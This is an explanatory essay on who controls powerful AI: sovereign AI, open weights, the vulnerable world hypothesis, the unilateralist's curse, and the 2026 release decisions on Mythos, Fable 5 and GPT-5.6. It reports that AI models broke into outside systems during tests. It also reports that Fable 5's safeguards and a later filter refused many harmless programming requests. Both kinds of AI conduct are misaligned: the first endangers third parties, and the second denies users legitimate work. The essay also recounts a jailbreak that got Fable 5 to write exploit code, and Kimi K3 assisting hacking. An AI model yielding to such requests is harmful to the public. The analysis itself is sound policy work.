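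Under Pettit's republican theory, governments should rule by general laws instead of case by case, so this looks like domination. But the theory is about how a state treats its own citizens. The United States can argue that it owes a military rival no such protection, and that it limits China's computing power to stop China from dominating others. These arguments are much weaker for restrictions on Kazakhstan.

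The United States depends on others too. Stanford HAI reports that nearly all the computing power behind leading models comes from chips made by one manufacturer in Taiwan. That gives Taiwan some influence over both the United States and China, though Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a disruption in chip supplies.

Military power depends almost entirely on how a country's capabilities compare with its rivals'. A country gains little from an air defence system twice as good as its old one if its neighbour's missiles have improved tenfold. The neighbour may not have to fire them, because the weaker government will change its policies in advance. The same holds for cyberattacks. Countries that Anthropic left out of early access to its Mythos model had less time to prepare for what such models can do.

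### Can a country buy independence?

Many governments have responded by trying to acquire "sovereign AI", a loose term for AI that a country controls itself. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI sell under that name. It found that Nvidia was supporting AI data centres in 25 countries and that OpenAI was running 18 national partnerships.

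These products give countries some control. Many keep government records and citizens' data inside the country, and some give local developers their first access to advanced chips. One of Microsoft's cloud services lets customers hold their own encryption keys, so Microsoft cannot read their data. In France, local companies run clouds built on Google's and Microsoft's technology, an arrangement meant to keep data out of reach of American authorities. For military and other sensitive work, a country can buy a system that runs with no connection to the supplier's network.

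Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the products often change the form of dependence without removing it. A country that builds everything on Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to another maker's. OpenAI's partners can adapt its models to local languages but cannot inspect or alter the underlying systems. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, which implies that they could receive such an order. OpenAI also decided on its own to shelve its planned data centre project in Britain.

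The survey covered the companies' flagship programmes and relied on public information, so it cannot show how the systems would perform in a real dispute. Still, if a supplier stopped cooperating, a country could keep using the chips in its domestic data centres but would receive no replacements, and it would immediately lose access to models hosted abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to seek more choice among suppliers, partly through open-source AI, because they consider complete self-sufficiency practically impossible. Smaller countries could also pool their money for a shared data centre, but they would then depend on one another.

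### Benefit sharing and the nuclear bargain

The countries and companies that lead in AI could instead share what they gain from it, through money, cheap services or time on their computers. This would raise the residents in the example from 2 to perhaps 4 while the firm stayed near 10. Sharing could do enormous good and might also secure the basic conditions that Anderson thinks equals need, but it would do less to reduce domination if the giver could stop at any time. Some countries already bargain for access by offering what they have. Meinhardt and colleagues describe how Iceland provided data in a partnership with OpenAI intended to help preserve its language.

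The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which governments began signing in 1968, put a similar exchange into law. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits states that have it to share it. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

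In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, though alliances also gave many countries less reason to build a bomb. The treaty's weakness is that it holds its members to their promises unequally. Inspectors check that members without nuclear weapons aren't building them, but the five recognized nuclear states, which promised to pursue disarmament, still have their arsenals more than half a century after the treaty took effect, and nobody can make them disarm. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

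An AI treaty might guarantee countries access to hosted models, computing power and a share of the profits if they agreed not to build or publish the most dangerous models. Weaker countries would then have a legal claim to these benefits instead of having to ask for them as a favour. But the treaty would be harder to enforce than one on nuclear material, because inspectors can measure uranium, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. Chips are easier to count, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had still brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The leading states would also have to accept inspections and limits, or the treaty would make their advantage permanent.

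### Do open weights equalise power?

Open weights seem to offer a simpler remedy, because anyone may take a copy without signing a treaty. The main objection is that those who are already powerful gain the most from them. Sharp and colleagues observe that rich companies have more of the computing power and engineers needed to use even a free model. A cloud company could run a million copies, learn from the model and keep its own improvements secret. In the example, publication might raise the residents from 2 to 3 and the firm from 10 to 20.

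The best reply is that domination depends on more than the size of the gap. People with their own copy of a model no longer need its developer's goodwill, and even people who cannot run one gain some protection because many competing companies can host it. If one company treats the translation bureau badly, the bureau can move to another and keep the model it knows. Extra copies may also bring the firm less than it hopes. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that adding more agents of the same kind can yield sharply diminishing returns.

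This reply works well for the bureau, which needs a good enough model and a supplier it can leave without much harm. The bureau loses little if a larger company runs a million copies of the same model. But the reply works badly for a small country facing a hostile neighbour with a hundred times its computing power. Both can download the same weights, but the right to keep a copy will not protect the small country's power grid from a neighbour that can run many more copies to look for a way in.

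## When does access for everyone put everyone at risk?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a hostile neighbour, a criminal gang or an angry former employee can use them to look for a way into a small country's power grid. Wide access may narrow the gap between the strong and the weak, but it can also give each person more power over everyone else. Someone who can black out a city has power over all its residents, even if they all have the same model, because they can't use their copies to restore the electricity.

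The number of people with access matters because very few people want to cause a disaster. Suppose one person in a million would do it if they could. If a hundred engineers have the means, there is about a one in 10,000 chance that at least one of them would do it. If a hundred million people have the means, about a hundred of them would.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

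Nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret there, since he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists not to publish. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the banned students would have wondered why and tried to guess. Sooner or later somebody would have blown up a city, and then somebody else would have blown up another.

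Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Three things define the default condition. Police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what more than 99% of people strongly oppose. States cannot reliably solve global problems together, especially when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

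The more damage one use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to make and still count as a black ball. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

Keeping a technology away from the public does not remove every danger. If a new weapon let the state that struck first escape retaliation, two frightened governments could start a catastrophic war even if no terrorists were involved.

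Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The urn can mislead because it suggests that a ball's colour is fixed from the start, while a technology's danger also depends on what else people have invented by then. A recipe for a virus is less dangerous in a world that can make a vaccine in a week. Bostrom allows for this by saying that new protection can remove a vulnerability, so the hypothesis partly depends on the prediction that protection will sometimes come too late.

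Bostrom's general remedy is real-time surveillance of everyone, which he thinks the world would need to be safe from any black ball that individuals could use. Whoever ran that system could dominate everyone else in Pettit's sense, even if they never abused it. But Bostrom suggests narrower measures for particular dangers. For example, governments could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. Hosted access to an AI model works in much the same way.

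### Attack, defence and who goes first

Suppose a model can find a serious flaw in the software that runs most of the world's websites. Thieves could use the model to break in unless the programmers who maintain the software use it first to fix the flaw. Even then, the fix protects only the sites that install it, and it gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. So defenders benefit most if they get the model early and everyone installs the fixes quickly. For this reason, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to a powerful model for defensive work.

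Defenders have used AI heavily. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand security flaws in one month. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. If programmers could find nearly every flaw before releasing a program, attackers would have little left to exploit.

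In the meantime, attackers have some advantages. They need only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that defenders have more to lose from its mistakes. A gang loses little if its AI agent crashes a hospital's server, but the hospital is harmed if its own agent does the same.

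Open weights add to the attackers' advantages because, as Seger and colleagues argue, anyone with the skill and computing power can remove a model's safeguards and train it to be better at dangerous tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't need to be removed to get help with hacking. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that it helped without objection, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

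The balance between attackers and defenders also differs by field. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can deliver a vaccine that quickly, so a model that helped equally with making viruses and making vaccines could still favour the attacker.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two European rabbits brought to Australia. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced rabbits, and only one of them had to think it was a good idea for this damage to happen.

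*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. When each member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone and is likely to have overestimated the benefits.

Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that *n* developers could each release one. Each developer studies the matter honestly but has a probability *p* of wrongly approving the release. The probability that one developer holds back is 1 − *p*, and the probability that all of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. So the probability that at least one developer releases the model is:

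1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With ten developers and *p* = 0.1, this comes to about 65%. If at least six of the ten had to agree to a release, the probability would be about 0.015%, or roughly one in 6,800. Each developer in this example wants what is best for everyone and judges nine out of ten harmful releases correctly.

Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If a release would do good and each developer had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, at least one would block it 65% of the time. Under the six-of-ten rule, the developers would block it only about 0.16% of the time.

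These figures assume that the developers make mistakes independently. But they hire from the same universities, read the same research and may use the same safety tests. If all ten relied entirely on one test, they would all be right or all be wrong, and voting would achieve nothing. The table shows what happens if that test wrongly passes a harmful model 10% of the time.

| How ten developers judge a harmful release | Chance of release if any one can act alone | Chance of release if six must agree |
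|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| With one shared test half the time, otherwise independently | 38% | 5% |
| Always with one shared test | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that a lone developer will release the model, but they also remove most of the protection that a vote provides. A vote therefore works best when the voters form their own opinions, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought".

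The formula also assumes that developers learn nothing from one another's restraint. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a sensible person would ask why nobody else had acted. It gives the example of 15 people who are each right 75% of the time. If all of them reason perfectly about the others, each person who favours acting will act only about 15% of the time, and the chance that somebody takes a harmful action falls from 99% to about 43%. A majority vote would bring it below 2%. Among AI developers, restraint is weaker evidence of danger than in the essay, because a company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep the weights secret.

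A more serious objection comes from history. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists people who did good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) likewise argues that a market society can benefit when people act against majority opinion. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have made history better overall. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies already discouraged independent action too much.

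But the case for letting mavericks act alone is much weaker when they cannot undo their actions. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one ward and stop if it failed, whereas a developer that publishes weights cannot run a small trial first or withdraw them later, and a mistake might harm people all over the world.

It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who considered building the technology and decided it was too dangerous. A vote among frontier developers would therefore be biased towards release. It would also leave out the public, which bears much of the risk.

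### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it adds to what people could already do with books, search engines and other models. A chemistry textbook might help a poisoner, for example, but removing it from one library would achieve little if every other library had a copy. Defenders of openness rely on this idea because almost any useful publication looks dangerous if critics count all the harm someone might do with it. If a criminal could get the same help elsewhere, withholding a model mainly hurts honest users.

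This is a good argument, but it depends on what counts as already available. A hosted model may be just as good at hacking as an open-weight one, but its provider can refuse requests and close accounts, so publishing a model with the same skills and no working safeguards still adds to the danger.

Small additions can also build up. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better at hacking than the last. Each developer can truthfully say that its release changed very little, yet the tenth model may be far more dangerous than anything available before the first. A government that judged each release only against the previous one might never find a reason to object.

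In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software that directs AI agents to break into computer systems, together with "cheap, capable open models" or hosted models from illegal resellers. Security professionals originally designed this kind of software to test their own defences. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

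The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that the agents' tools gave them no new capability. It also said organisations could prevent nearly all of these attacks by following good security practice. This assessment supports the defenders of openness, and the attacks do far less damage than the devastation Bostrom has in mind.

But the NCSC also found that the agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people without such tools, and cost little to run. If an attack becomes a hundred times cheaper, a gang can afford to attack a hundred small businesses instead of one, even without any new skills. An estimate of marginal risk that counts only new capabilities would leave out these extra attacks.

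The post does not show how much of the rise came from open weights, because attackers also get hosted models from illegal resellers. Keeping weights secret would not have stopped those attackers, though it would have given providers more chances to catch them.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried to keep the marginal risk of an open-weight release low by changing what the model learned. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's hacking ability had risen steadily during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

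Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing, which would let an attacker take control.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |
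| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

These scores come from Maier and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. A model that is good at understanding and repairing programs has learned much of what it needs to break them, so a developer probably cannot remove its hacking skills completely without making it worse at ordinary programming.

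Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from extending the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. By Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro did not set a new record for open models. It scored about five points below DeepSeek's model, but would have scored about five points above it without the removal.

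Moonshot could reasonably say that its release added little to what attackers could already do, but this was true because DeepSeek had released a model earlier. If DeepSeek makes the same argument about its next model, each company can use the other's releases to justify its own while both companies' models get better at hacking.

### How much time does caution buy?

Vetted access can give defenders a head start until attackers get a similar model. Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro is already close to the leading American models on ordinary coding. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap is wider in hacking, where the government institutes found K3 far behind the leading American models and Moonshot places K3.1 Pro at least three months behind. Defenders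 can therefore expect a head start of some months, or less if somebody steals the weights or gains access to an approved account.

A few months is plenty of time to fix a web browser that updates itself, but much too short for a hospital whose scanner runs on software the manufacturer no longer supports. Vetted access would help more if the organisations receiving it had to share their fixes with the hospital, and if somebody paid to replace the scanner.

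Staged release gives developers time to notice problems, but they can't reverse a step once they publish the weights. A developer that plans to publish weights can therefore offer the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, but for less than two weeks. That may be long enough to catch an obvious fault, but criminals may need longer to build a model into their tools.

Filtering the training data lowered the hacking score of Moonshot's model by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the improvement over K3 that the model would otherwise have made. K3 was already public by August, so if progress continues at roughly this rate, filtering delays a given level of hacking skill by weeks. Attackers could shorten the delay by training the model on security material themselves. Filtering might work better against dangers that depend on rare facts, such as the details of making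 a particular pathogen, because a model is less likely to learn those facts from ordinary data.

Unlike the other two measures, filtering needs no monitoring after release, so it makes sense for any developer that has already decided to publish weights. But it is a poor reason to publish a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

Delaying a model's release helps only if defenders can use the time. Programmers can fix thousands of flaws in three months, so a short period of access for vetted users, followed by wider release, may be a sensible policy for a model whose main danger is hacking. The same delay would be much less useful for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because governments may need years to build better ways of detecting outbreaks and making vaccines. The weights of such a model should stay unpublished until those defences exist. But even if nine developers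 followed that rule, a tenth could still publish, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

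## Who decided which AI models were released in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public because it was too good at hacking. Instead, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Over the next three months, two companies and the US government decided who could use the most capable American models. The public had no formal part in these decisions and usually learned of them afterwards.

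| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Who could use the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Vetted access to Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Wider vetted access | Anthropic, after working with the US government | About 150 more, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Public launch of Fable 5, vetted access to Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Anyone (Fable 5); a few approved partners (Mythos 5) |
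| 12 June | Ban on foreign nationals using either model | US Commerce Department | No customers, because Anthropic could not check nationality |
| 26 June | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | About 20 companies |
| 26 June to 1 July | Return of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | US government | Some American organisations first, then Fable 5's users worldwide |
| 8 July | Clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | US government | Anyone, once OpenAI launched it |

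### Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview could find software flaws that the developers had missed, and could then write code to exploit them. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* treats the ability to write exploits as the bigger change. Attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of discovered flaws, and turning a flaw into a working attack used to take experts a long time. Mythos could potentially do it alone within minutes or hours.

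Anthropic called its vetted-access programme Project Glasswing. The 11 founding partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and about 40 other organisations also took part. Anthropic provided $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to support open-source security work.

Just Security cites reports that the White House was soon opposing Anthropic's plan to give another 70 organisations access to Mythos. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, and President Trump had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Despite this, some agencies were testing Mythos.

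On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They were based in more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion was that a successful attack on the organisation's software could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

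By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. At the historical rate, attackers would have exploited 500 or 600 of them. The real number could have been much higher, because a model like Mythos removes most of the work that slowed attackers down. But a flaw stays dangerous until somebody repairs it, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and repairing flaws as the new bottleneck. It did not say in its announcement how many the partners had repaired.

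The restriction also had drawbacks. Just Security points out that the April group left out schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford good defences or that run old systems for which no fixes exist. The June expansion helped some of them, directly or through the companies that maintain their software. Still, only about 200 organisations had such tools, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need them. Those left out may move their systems to a few large cloud companies that have early access, which would make them safer but more dependent on those companies.

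Officials in allied European governments had a different complaint, asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security so much. Anthropic had a reason to start with few partners, since each new partner is another way for access to leak. But even with few partners, at least one unauthorised group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

### Fable 5 and the export control order

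In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not built safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level models and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the new Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic reconciled the two by making the safeguards that pass risky requests to an older model so strict that they also caught many harmless requests. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch. But Anthropic decided for itself when they were good enough, and it had a lot of money at stake. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that wider sales could help the company as it raced OpenAI to list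 its shares.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

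The department cited national security but gave Anthropic no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic later learned more about the cause. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

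Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the exploit code at issue added almost nothing to what attackers could already do, because eight other models could write it. These included Anthropic's own smallest model and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that an American order could not withdraw. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but its claim is specific enough for outsiders to check. If the claim is right, the shutdown protected very few people. The government may have known of something worse, but it published no evidence that would let anyone else judge.

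The ban was also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, yet the order barred only foreigners. It also covered Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners used for defence and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. The use of export controls may explain the mismatch, since they apply to foreigners and foreign countries. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests instead that the administration was using the law to hurt a company it disliked. The March dispute makes this plausible but does not prove it.

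Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month. In *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*, Rieger (2026) quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calling the order a "massive wake-up call". Cohere sells its own models and so benefits from such worries, but the order did give other countries a new reason to want sovereign AI.

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had to do in return. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to help test them, and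 a share of its computing power. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5's return to other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and the 20 approved companies

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology made the request. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government wanted to be sure OpenAI had adequate safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model first.

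OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and about 20 companies got the model on 26 June. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. Everyone else had to wait, including security teams that might have used the model to repair their own software.

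OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* defends the limited preview as the quickest way to a broad launch but objects to making such previews routine, because they keep the best tools from people who need them. OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the largest version, was below the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete, working attack. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

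The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, after 12 days. The delay was short, and officials had a fair reason to be careful because the model was about as good at hacking as one that Anthropic had refused to release. But the 20 companies could use it during those 12 days while their competitors could not, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those companies.

### Executive Order 14409

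Trump had already ordered officials to design a procedure for such cases. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had planned to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before the signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

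The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. Because this review comes before even vetted access begins, officials would have a say at the stage where Anthropic acted alone in April.

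Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This could help the organisations that Glasswing missed, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order provides no new money. The analysis also warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

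One clause prohibits using the section on frontier models to require a licence to release AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different legal power to end foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

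Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now acts as a licensing authority. It sets the standards that a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells the company when it may release the model. OpenAI was formally free to refuse the White House's request in June, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market, so the request carried an implied threat.

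Conner mainly worries that a president could abuse secret rules. In one hypothetical example, a president approves one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. In another, a president holds up one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the order against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

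The system's critics include Dean Ball, who once advised the Trump administration on AI and now often criticises it. Roytburg and Nolan quote him describing an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which agencies normally publish a proposed rule and take public comments.

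"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June, when two companies could not sell their best models widely until officials agreed. It is less clear whether the word describes the system since August. If companies can ignore the framework without punishment, they do not need a licence, but only people who have seen the framework and know how officials apply it can tell whether companies can do so.

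### The White House Accord

Austin recounts that by September Trump was instead threatening the frontier companies with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development. Officials who can hold back a model without published rules can also press a company to release one before the company thinks it is safe.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's name for AI. It followed several cases in which AI models had broken into outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

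- controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor who checks them independently;
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal duties but leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

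The four layers could catch a company whose safeguards do not work, but the company still decides whether to release a model and who gets it. An auditor could confirm that every control on Mythos works and have no reason to ask why a hospital in Kenya cannot use it. The companies also hire their own auditors, so an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, manages the government's side. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names its heads as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The FTC was already investigating several of the companies that had signed. Austin argues that this gives the administration two ways to control them. Competition law can forbid agreements between rivals, even about safety.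 The Accord appears to permit the companies' meetings, but the administration could still threaten to enforce the law if they agreed on something it disliked, such as a slowdown.

On 3 December the task force and the companies set the first deadlines. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Setting dates makes it easier for outsiders to notice when a company misses a commitment.

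### The companies' own standards body

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also building the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would coordinate safety tests before release and incident reports afterwards. The companies would pay for it. They say they have modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

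The staff of a body like this could understand the models better than most officials do, and it could update a test in days. It might also reduce the danger, at least among its members, that the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. But Austin points out that FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA has no such supervisor, so if its members all wanted to release a model that their own tests had flagged, nobody above them could stop it. A developer outside the group, such as Moonshot, could ignore SAFA.

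### Secrecy, speed and a process set by law

Officials sometimes have good reasons to decide quickly and in private. If they learn that a simple trick lets people use a public model for expert-level hacking, publishing the trick to justify a shutdown would teach it to attackers. Attackers could also use the trick while officials spent three months consulting the public. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, so a long consultation about Glasswing's membership could have used up much of the defenders' head start. Even the government's test of hacking skills may need to stay secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold.

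These are reasons to keep particular facts secret for a limited time, but not to hide who decides, what standard a model has to meet or how a company can appeal. Publishing those rules would teach an attacker very little. It could also make emergency decisions faster, because a company that already knew the standard could start fixing its model at once instead of working out what the government was worried about.

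Anthropic made a similar argument in a statement on the night of the shutdown. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. It had an obvious interest in saying this after losing its best products for weeks, and equal rules would also bind its competitors. But the merits of the argument do not depend on who makes it, and it also applies to Anthropic's own decisions about access. No law governed the choice of Glasswing partners, and Anthropic announced no way for a hospital it left out to appeal.

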